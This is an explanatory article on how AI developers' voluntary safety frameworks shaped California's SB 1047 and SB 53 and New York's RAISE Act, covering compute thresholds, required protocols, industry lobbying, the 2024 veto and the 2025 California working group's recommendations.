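# How developers' safety frameworks shaped California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

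## Frontier developers, their safety frameworks and the two state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) are the first two American state laws aimed at catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models. Both require large AI developers to write and publish a document describing how they will find and reduce the gravest risks from their models, and then to follow it. Neither law specifies which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The idea came from the industry, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each voluntarily published such a document before any American legislature passed a bill on the subject. The laws keep much of the structure of those documents and add a penalty for developers that don't follow their own.

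### Which models and which companies

Both laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, which a company can check. In everyday use, the term means the most capable models at the moment. Under SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a frontier model is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. This total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that shape how a model behaves. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computation behind published models, puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of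 the threshold.

The state laws set their thresholds in computation because models trained with more of it tend to do better on tests of ability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it a useful proxy for capability for that reason. A company can also work out the size of a training run before starting it, but nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained and tested. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, traces the state thresholds back to Executive Order 14110. That order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

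The compute threshold can miss risky models, though. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models fell below the threshold even though federal testers found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. More efficient training methods could also produce dangerous abilities in models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature has to adopt any change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out.

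A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue has lighter duties under SB 53. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents (serious events that the statute lists) and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law covers a company that trains no frontier models, whatever its revenue, even if it uses another company's model.

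### What a developer framework is

A developer framework is a document that a company writes voluntarily to explain how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models, and its core is a conditional promise.

Suppose a company worries that a future model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its framework sets a capability threshold, which the model reaches if it can guide a person with ordinary scientific training through steps that would otherwise need an expert. To test for this before release, specialists question the model on the hard parts of the work, and the company compares people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. If the first group does much better, the model has reached the threshold, and the framework requires the company to filter out dangerous answers. The company must also tighten security around the model's weights, the numbers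 that make up the trained model, so that a thief cannot copy them and run the model without the filter. The company does not release the model until these safeguards are in place.

A company writes its safety framework early so that it decides what would count as dangerous before it has a finished product it wants to sell. But under every early framework, the company also chose the threshold, designed the test and interpreted the result.

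Anthropic published the first of the three best-known safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, other companies promised similar documents in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since. None of these documents was legally required in the United States when it first appeared.

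California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that it was building on developers' voluntary frameworks. In the act's findings, it described these frameworks as an "industry best practice" among the major developers, but noted that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. Both states call the document they require a frontier AI framework, and its central element is the same conditional promise that developers had made voluntarily. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares the American laws with Chinese policy, describes California's version as an account of how a developer assesses dangerous capabilities and what precautions it will take once a model passes a threshold, and finds New York's much the same.

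### What the two laws require

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework for managing catastrophic risk, broadly the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The framework must cover ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models used only internally. The developer must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which can form part of the system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from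 internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees with safety responsibilities who report dangers. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, though the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. The act deliberately leaves open what a framework should promise and, in the words of a committee analysis for the California Assembly, "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

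The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reports that the act uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue, California's language for the framework and much of California's transparency report. It differs mostly in state oversight. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or having enough facts to believe so. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations, including further reporting requirements. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies the company and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first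 violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. CSIS notes that an early version included whistleblower protections, but the final act does not.

### How the laws came about

Both statutes derive from SB 1047, a broader California bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. After the veto, Newsom commissioned expert advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) presented that advice under the motto "trust but verify". Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, went through the California legislature while New York's bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. Hochul signed the New York bill on the understanding that the state's legislature would then pass a chapter amendment, which in New York changes a newly signed law on terms agreed with the governor.

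| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 28 May 2025 | California's Senate passes an early version of SB 53, 37 to 0 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act; California's working group publishes its report |
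| 12–13 September 2025 | California's Assembly passes the final SB 53, 59 to 7, and the Senate agrees, 29 to 8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 6 January 2026 | New York legislators introduce the chapter amendment |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditors |
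| 18 September 2026 | Newsom issues Executive Order N-9-26 |
| 18 November 2026 | California publishes recommendations for further AI safety laws |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect; California's first annual reports under SB 53 fall due |

The votes on SB 53 come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Some accounts confuse the date the law takes effect. CSIS says it applies from January 2027, but the National Law Review gives 1 January 2026, with only some provisions following a year later. The statute's deadlines explain the difference, because the state agencies' annual reports begin in 2027.

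The laws of September 2026 do not change the framework duty in SB 53. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, they regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to hire an auditor. The executive order convened experts to advise on strengthening California's existing AI safety laws. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the recommendations of 18 November include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. These are proposals for legislation, so the duties described above still apply.

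### Who is covered in practice

SB 53 does not create a public register of the companies it covers, and published accounts disagree about how many models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at zero and describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. CSIS, citing Epoch AI, counted three models as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

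Brookings is almost certainly wrong about this. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, and it rates that estimate as high-precision. Even GPT-4, two years older, was within a factor of five of the threshold. The claim is also inconsistent with Brookings' own list of five to eight covered companies, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Whatever its revenue, a company is not a frontier developer unless it has trained a frontier model or started training one.

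CSIS's count of three is better, but it is best read as a minimum. Developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, so Epoch AI estimates it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the hardware and the length of the run. Where a company reveals too little for that, Epoch may infer the figure from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. An earlier Epoch table, which stops in mid-2025, puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 below the threshold at 6.4 × 10^25 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above it at 1.5 × 10^26, though it warns that the second figure is speculative. CSIS's later list puts GPT-4.5 above the threshold and Claude Opus 4 below it. The earlier table gives no figure for several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

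Because of such gaps, CSIS's three models include none from Anthropic or Google, even though the same report discusses Anthropic's Mythos, whose reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities alarmed the White House in April 2026. Three is also fewer than Epoch AI projected in May 2025, when it expected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and around thirty by the start of 2027. Even its conservative scenario had about ten by 2027. Growth may have been slower than Epoch expected, but it seems likelier that companies trained models above the threshold without publishing the figures outsiders would need to count them.

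The statute can also cover developers that no public tally would include, because it applies from the start of a training run, while Epoch's projections include only publicly known models.

A single model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer, so the number of models hardly matters for the framework duty. On public estimates, OpenAI and xAI qualify, and Singer and Phillips-Robins expected in October 2025 that other major laboratories soon would too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind very probably qualify by now, and Meta probably does. Microsoft is harder to classify from public information, because Epoch's mid-2025 table lists no Microsoft model at even a tenth of the threshold. Revenue is unlikely to exclude any of these companies, particularly as the law includes affiliates' revenue, so Google DeepMind counts together with its parent, Alphabet.

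All of this depends on what developers choose to reveal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined thresholds of this kind in three jurisdictions and found that none had an independent technical way to check the figures companies report. New York's regulator will at least learn from disclosure statements which companies consider themselves covered. In California, which companies to cover is still an open question, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the decisions the state faces as it puts SB 53 into practice. Under the act, the Department of Technology should aim, when it reviews the definitions, for ones that people outside the company can verify.

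## SB 1047's safety and security protocol

Before SB 1047, Senator Wiener outlined SB 294, a bill that would require AI laboratories to "practice responsible scaling". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* describes this as testing the most advanced models for safety risks and telling the state how the laboratory would respond if it found any. The words "responsible scaling" also appear in the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

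SB 1047 spelled out a similar duty in much more detail. It applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. When the bill reached the Assembly in June 2024, the largest existing models had used about a tenth of that many operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill's rules would apply only to future models.

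### What the protocol had to contain

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to have a written safety and security protocol before starting to train a covered model. The protocol had to manage risks throughout the model's life and state that compliance was required to train, run or possess the model, or to give outsiders access to it.

The bill listed nine things a protocol had to do. Most importantly, the protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's legal duty to take reasonable care. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them. A developer would presumably have had to replace a promise to "test thoroughly for biological risks" with something more specific, such as a promise that a certain number of virologists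 would question the model before release.

The protocol also had to identify a testing procedure for judging whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm broadly meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer had to explain how its tests dealt with changes people might make to the model after training, and with the possible use of the model to build another dangerous one. The remaining items covered how the developer would meet its other obligations and put its safeguards into practice, when it would shut the model down, and how it could amend the protocol.

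The bill did not name any particular test or require capability thresholds, which are central to developers' frameworks. A company could include thresholds, but the legal standard was the one set by the bill, an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

SB 1047 required a developer to write its protocol before training a model, and so to commit to a testing procedure before knowing what the model could do. The developer then had to assess the model before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. This requirement would have covered a company that used an unreleased model in its own business. The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure.

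The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance. Every year, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General, with the first due within 30 days of the model's release or first use. The statement had to assess the risk that following the protocol might not be enough to prevent a critical harm, which would have been an unusual thing to ask an executive to sign.

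The developer had to review the protocol annually to account for the model's changing capabilities and industry best practice. It had to publish a copy and send one to the Attorney General, and do both again within 30 days of any material change. It could make only the redactions reasonably needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could ask for the unredacted version, which was exempt from California's public records law. The developer had to keep that version for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards.

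### The duty of care and the ban on release

Much of SB 1047's safety and security protocol resembled what leading developers already did under their own frameworks, but the bill also included duties that did not depend on what a company had promised.

A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. It could not release a covered model, or use it for anything other than training and evaluation, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such a harm.

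A developer's safety framework leaves the company to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, regardless of the company's own test results.

Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, which already lets people sue those who carelessly injure them. This may be why the blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, judged transparency to be the bill's main addition to existing law. That seems fair for lawsuits after a disaster, but it understates the importance of the ban on release, which the Attorney General could have enforced before anyone was hurt.

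The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only when a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that took $100 million of computing power. The Attorney General could also ask for a court order, even if the violation had caused no harm. A developer that skipped a test in its own protocol but hurt nobody could have faced an order to run the test, but probably no penalty.

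### A developer that follows its protocol

Suppose a developer's protocol requires biologists to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer runs every test and releases the model with all the required filters. Months later, someone gets around the filters and uses the model to make a pathogen that kills hundreds of people. Has the developer broken the law?

Under SB 1047, a developer that implemented its protocol as written would have met its duty to do so, but a court could still have found that it had not taken reasonable care. The court would have considered how faithfully the developer followed the protocol, how good the protocol was, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Under the bill, these factors were all "relevant but not conclusive".

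If other developers routinely hired outsiders to try to defeat their filters and this one did not, following its protocol perfectly would have done little to show that it took reasonable care. The protocol might also have been unlawful, because the bill required it to contain protections that would satisfy the duty of care. The deaths alone would not have proved a breach. If the company's testing was as good as anyone's and the attacker used a method no one had foreseen, a court would probably have found that it took reasonable care.

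The ban on release is harder to apply to a careful developer that failed to detect an unreasonable risk posed by its model. The ban did not mention reasonable care, and the bill's list of considerations applied only to whether a developer had taken such care. Read literally, the ban could have covered this developer. A court might have avoided that result by asking what the developer could have known when it released the model. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to choose between these readings.

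Following the protocol would have helped a developer's defense but not guaranteed its success. This would have given companies a reason to write a protocol that was good as well as easy to follow.

### Shutdown, the board and computing clusters

Before training, a developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The developer decided in its protocol when it would carry out a shutdown, and it had to consider whether a sudden one might disrupt critical infrastructure such as power or water systems.

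The limit to copies under the developer's control mattered for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an earlier version of the requirement would make such models harder to release, because companies could not switch off copies on other people's computers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection narrowed the definition in June and assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

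The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within California's Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five members, including experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Legislative leaders would have chosen the other four. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

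The board would have approved the rules and guidance that the agency wrote, not individual models or protocols. From 2027, the agency would have updated the computation thresholds every year, set binding rules for the outside audits that the bill required, and issued guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have had to consider that guidance, but it would not have been binding. The agency could have changed which models the law covered without a new vote in the legislature, but it could not have removed the $100 million cost requirement.

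SB 1047 also set requirements for operators of computing clusters, including companies that trained no models themselves. Developer frameworks had no equivalent. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of connected machines that could train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would need just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the bill required the operator to identify the customer, record how it paid and assess whether it meant to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's training or use of models.

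### How the protocol changed during 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions of the bill from early June to late August, and at least one from May. The early June version let developers avoid most of the requirements through a "limited duty exemption". To qualify, a developer had to give reasonable assurance before training, when there was no model to test, that its model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the Assembly's privacy committee removed the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would need a protocol.

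The same committee amended the bill to prohibit developers outright from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text required them to "refrain" from doing so, which the committee thought might only mean trying their best.

Later amendments, most of them in August, softened the standard developers had to meet and required them to publish the protocol instead of only filing it with a state office.

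| Matter | Committee's version, June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What the protocol had to provide | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | Protections that would satisfy a duty of reasonable care |
| Risk that triggered the ban on release | That the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm | That the model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm |
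| Who received the protocol | The Frontier Model Division, a new state office | The public and the Attorney General, with redactions; the Attorney General could request the full text |
| Time allowed for sending changes | 10 business days | 30 days, for material changes |
| State oversight | The Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | The Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board to approve its rules |
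| Basis for the largest penalties | Cost of developing the model, excluding labor | Cost of the computing power used to train it |

The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care is the most significant of these. Reasonable assurance requires a developer to vouch that its model will not pose an unreasonable risk, whereas reasonable care is a standard for the developer's conduct, which it can meet even if harm results.

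### What Anthropic and OpenAI told lawmakers

Many of the August changes followed proposals from Anthropic. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature adopted all of Anthropic's amendments. It approved of what it called the bill's "safety core": companies should have a protocol, be honest about it and have a reason to make it effective. It objected to the state setting standards for the protocol and suing companies for large penalties before any harm had occurred.

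Anthropic based this objection partly on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, yet the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. Anthropic argued that state officials could easily require the wrong things if the company that wrote the first such policy was still working out what it meant. Anthropic also thought it impractical to specify every test before a training run that might last for months.

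Under Anthropic's proposal, each company would decide what its protocol contained. Before any catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm. Anthropic agreed that courts would be right not to blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that AI developers were different because they could train their models to refuse.

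This plan would have given Anthropic considerable freedom to set its own rules but exposed it to lawsuits if those rules proved inadequate. The legislature adopted parts of it. The final bill had no Frontier Model Division and no rules on uniform pricing for computing and AI models. It required developers to publish the protocol instead of filing it with a state office, and it made the protocol's quality a factor in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. But it kept the duties on computing clusters, the whistleblower protections for contractors and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. Wiener said the amendments had taken Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

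On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own proposal. It now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. The first benefit it listed was the protocol. It said that some companies still had no such document, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its tests. Anthropic was still concerned that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and that auditors would have to assess something as open-ended as reasonable care.

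OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on the same day. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and federal agencies had the expertise to deal with them (OpenAI, 2024). It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. The letter mentioned safety and security protocols only as an example of a state taking on national security work. OpenAI did not say that the required contents were wrong or that it would struggle to write such a document, which would have been hard to argue given its own Preparedness Framework.

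Wiener replied that he too would prefer Congress to act but doubted it would, as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports. He also pointed out that a company could not escape the bill by leaving California, since it applied to anyone doing business there.

### Had companies already promised this?

In the same reply, Wiener said the bill asked large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from his office, makes the broader claim that SB 1047 "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

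The claim about testing is well supported. In its July letter, Anthropic described the protocols as "broadly similar in spirit" to its own framework and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic, and added that 16 companies had promised in Seoul to publish such documents. Anthropic had an interest in presenting its own practice as the model for the law, but the Assembly's privacy committee, which did not, also thought the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

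SB 1047 went beyond the companies' voluntary frameworks. Under the bill, a court could compare one company's protocol with its competitors', and the Attorney General could seek an order against a release. The bill also required a signed annual statement and set penalties. Companies could rewrite their voluntary frameworks whenever they liked. A developer could still amend its protocol under SB 1047, but the new version also had to satisfy the duty of care.

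In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047 left the details of the protocol to the companies, but when it endorsed SB 53 the following year, it referred to the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." The 2024 description is closer to the bill's text on the protocol, which prescribed topics and a standard of care but no particular tests. The later phrase better fits the shutdown capability the bill required, and perhaps the requirement to record tests so that others could repeat them.

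### What Newsom rejected

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to regulate. He argued that because it used training cost and computation, it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply "stringent standards" to a large model performing even the most basic functions.

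Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and to keep pace with the technology. He did not explain why the bill's annual updates to its computation thresholds would fail to do this.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and called for proactive guardrails and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He did not criticize the bill's protocol. He also did not name the duty of reasonable care, the ban on release or the shutdown requirement, though he may have had them in mind when he mentioned stringent standards. The message is therefore a poor guide to what he would accept. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and contained neither a general duty of care nor a ban on release.

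Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, that California should leave the subject to Washington. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, provided that it was based on evidence and science. He ended his message by promising to work with the legislature, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics on another approach, which could include legislation. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of the large AI companies.

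## What the 2025 California working group recommended

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to help California decide what guardrails advanced AI needed. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and a former California Supreme Court justice; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of UC Berkeley's computing college. The three led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

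Governor Gavin Newsom wanted an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models and their risks, according to his office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). The working group made few forecasts of its own. For the state of the technology, it relied on the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts who disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. The group's main contribution was a set of policy principles supported by historical case studies.

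The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024) promised the governor and the legislature a draft report in early 2025 and a final version by the summer. The three co-leads published the draft on 18 March and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June, almost three weeks after California's Senate had passed an early version of SB 53. The final report took no position on that bill or any other, and it did not cover AI's effects on jobs or the environmental impact of data centers.

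### What "trust but verify" means

The working group's motto rests on two premises. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the state should draw on their expertise. They also have a commercial interest in what they say about those models, so outsiders should be able to check their claims.

Under this approach, developers would still decide which tests to run, which safeguards to use and whether to release a model. The working group did not propose that the state approve models or ban risky releases. It wanted developers to disclose five things: how they acquire training data, what risks they have found and how they reduce them, how they secure their model weights, how they test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. Policymakers would set clear standards for these disclosures. Independent researchers, whistleblowers and incident reports would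 provide evidence that did not rely on developers' own claims.

Suppose a company claims that its new model gives amateurs no useful help with biological weapons. The company would run its own tests, publish the results and describe its safeguards. Researchers who had no contract with the company could then try to get around those safeguards without risking a ban or a lawsuit. An employee who knew the company had skipped a test could report it, but neither the researchers nor the employee could stop the release. If the model later contributed to a serious incident, the company would have to tell the state.

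The group generally preferred disclosure to the public over disclosure to the government alone, because journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm. It accepted that some details should go only to a government agency or a trusted auditor. But it thought the industry was so secretive that it could publish much more with little risk to security or trade secrets. Companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and their competitors know some of it.

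### From uncertain evidence to disclosure

Newsom had asked for regulation based on evidence, and the working group counted simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that had already happened. It pointed out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode. This broad definition mattered to the group's argument because a stricter one would have favored waiting until a catastrophe had occurred.

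There is clear evidence that people use AI for scams and that models can be biased or violate privacy. The evidence on biological attacks and loss of human control is growing but inconclusive, and experts' estimates of when these risks might arise range from months to decades. Regulating early could impose useless rules, but waiting could leave no time to respond, so the working group favored policies that generate evidence. Disclosure is useful whether or not the risks prove serious, since it can reveal a danger early or show that stricter rules are unnecessary.

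The group recommended deciding which risks deserve attention by looking at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. A model that lists well-known pathogens adds almost no risk, while one that guides an amateur through making a pathogen could add a great deal. SB 53 applies the same idea by excluding risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. But marginal risk is hard to measure, and the group noted that there were no common standards for assessing how much AI adds to human capabilities.

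The best-known part of the report is its comparison with tobacco. By the mid-1950s, researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but the companies funded public statements that emphasized uncertainty. They lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packs, which became the first federally required warning in 1966, and fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. After decades of litigation, the companies settled in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the settlement's first 25 years.

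The working group concluded that companies should disclose their internal research on risks, but that disclosure is not enough. Tobacco companies had confused the public about evidence that was already available, so someone independent has to check what companies claim.

Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison with the tobacco industry unfair because AI companies voluntarily publish safety frameworks and system cards. The group replied in the final report that it was not attributing the tobacco industry's motives to AI developers. Its argument applies to any company that knows more than the public and profits from the product, whatever its motives. A bigger weakness is that tobacco companies concealed what they knew, whereas AI developers often don't know how dangerous their models are. The oil industry, the report's other example of corporate secrecy, is closer to AI in this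 respect because the harm was still a forecast, as the gravest harms from AI are today. ExxonMobil's researchers made fairly accurate projections of global warming while the company publicly dismissed such projections as speculative.

### What the group made of developers' frameworks

The working group saw developer frameworks as a promising start, but wrote that it was too early to know whether companies would act on them. It wanted policy to give companies reasons to write and follow frameworks, especially where competition might discourage them from doing so. It also thought the frameworks could help the industry agree on which risks to track and how to measure them.

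The group used disclosures based on these frameworks as evidence that risks were growing. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The report would have had much less evidence of recent dangers without the companies' voluntary testing.

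But the group found large gaps in what companies disclosed. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they published. Their average scores were 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for the effects of their models in use. Because the scores measure openness, a company with a low score may still do good safety work, but outsiders cannot judge it. Outsiders also could not tell whether leading developers used some standard protections against insiders stealing model weights. When developers hired outside testers, it was often unclear how much access the testers had and whether they were free to publish their findings.

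The working group did not explicitly recommend a law requiring every large developer to write a framework and follow it. It mentioned that Illinois and New York were considering bills on published safety protocols, and it called for incentives to adopt such practices. The central duty in SB 53 therefore goes further than anything the report recommended on frameworks.

### Checks from outside the company

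The group considered independent assessment essential because developers cannot fully understand the risks of their own models. Thousands of outsiders, with a wider range of backgrounds than a company's staff or contractors, are willing to look for flaws. Many developers' terms of service prohibited safety research, so a researcher who exposed a flaw could lose access to the model or face legal action. The group supported a legal safe harbor for this research, like the ones for people who look for security flaws in software. It also wanted a system for passing on warnings, since a technique that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

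The group suggested protecting whistleblowers who report serious risks even when their company has broken no law. For example, an employee might see a company release a model in violation of its own safety policy, which could be dangerous but was not illegal while the policy was voluntary. SB 53 partly solves this by making the framework binding, so breaking it violates the act. The group also raised the question of protecting contractors but noted that this would cost companies more.

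The working group recommended an incident reporting system that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It advised defining incidents narrowly at first, because broad definitions in other fields had buried important reports among trivial ones, and letting agencies widen the definition later. The group also suggested exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they tested their models sufficiently before release and published a summary. This exemption would undermine the system, which exists largely to catch problems that testing misses.

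The group advised against relying on training computation alone to decide which developers and models to regulate. It considered computation a useful initial filter, but a poor guide to how many people will use a model or what they will do with it. It thought test results and user numbers would better reflect the risk, but there was no agreement on which tests to trust, and developers of open models may not know who uses their models. The group also cautioned against general measures of company size, such as headcount, because small companies can build powerful models.

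The working group wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a company was covered. Under an earlier AI policy in New York, companies had decided this for themselves, and the group warned that this could lead to widespread noncompliance. The group also wanted a way to update whatever thresholds lawmakers chose, by changing what they measured as well as adjusting the numbers.

### Reception and changes to the draft

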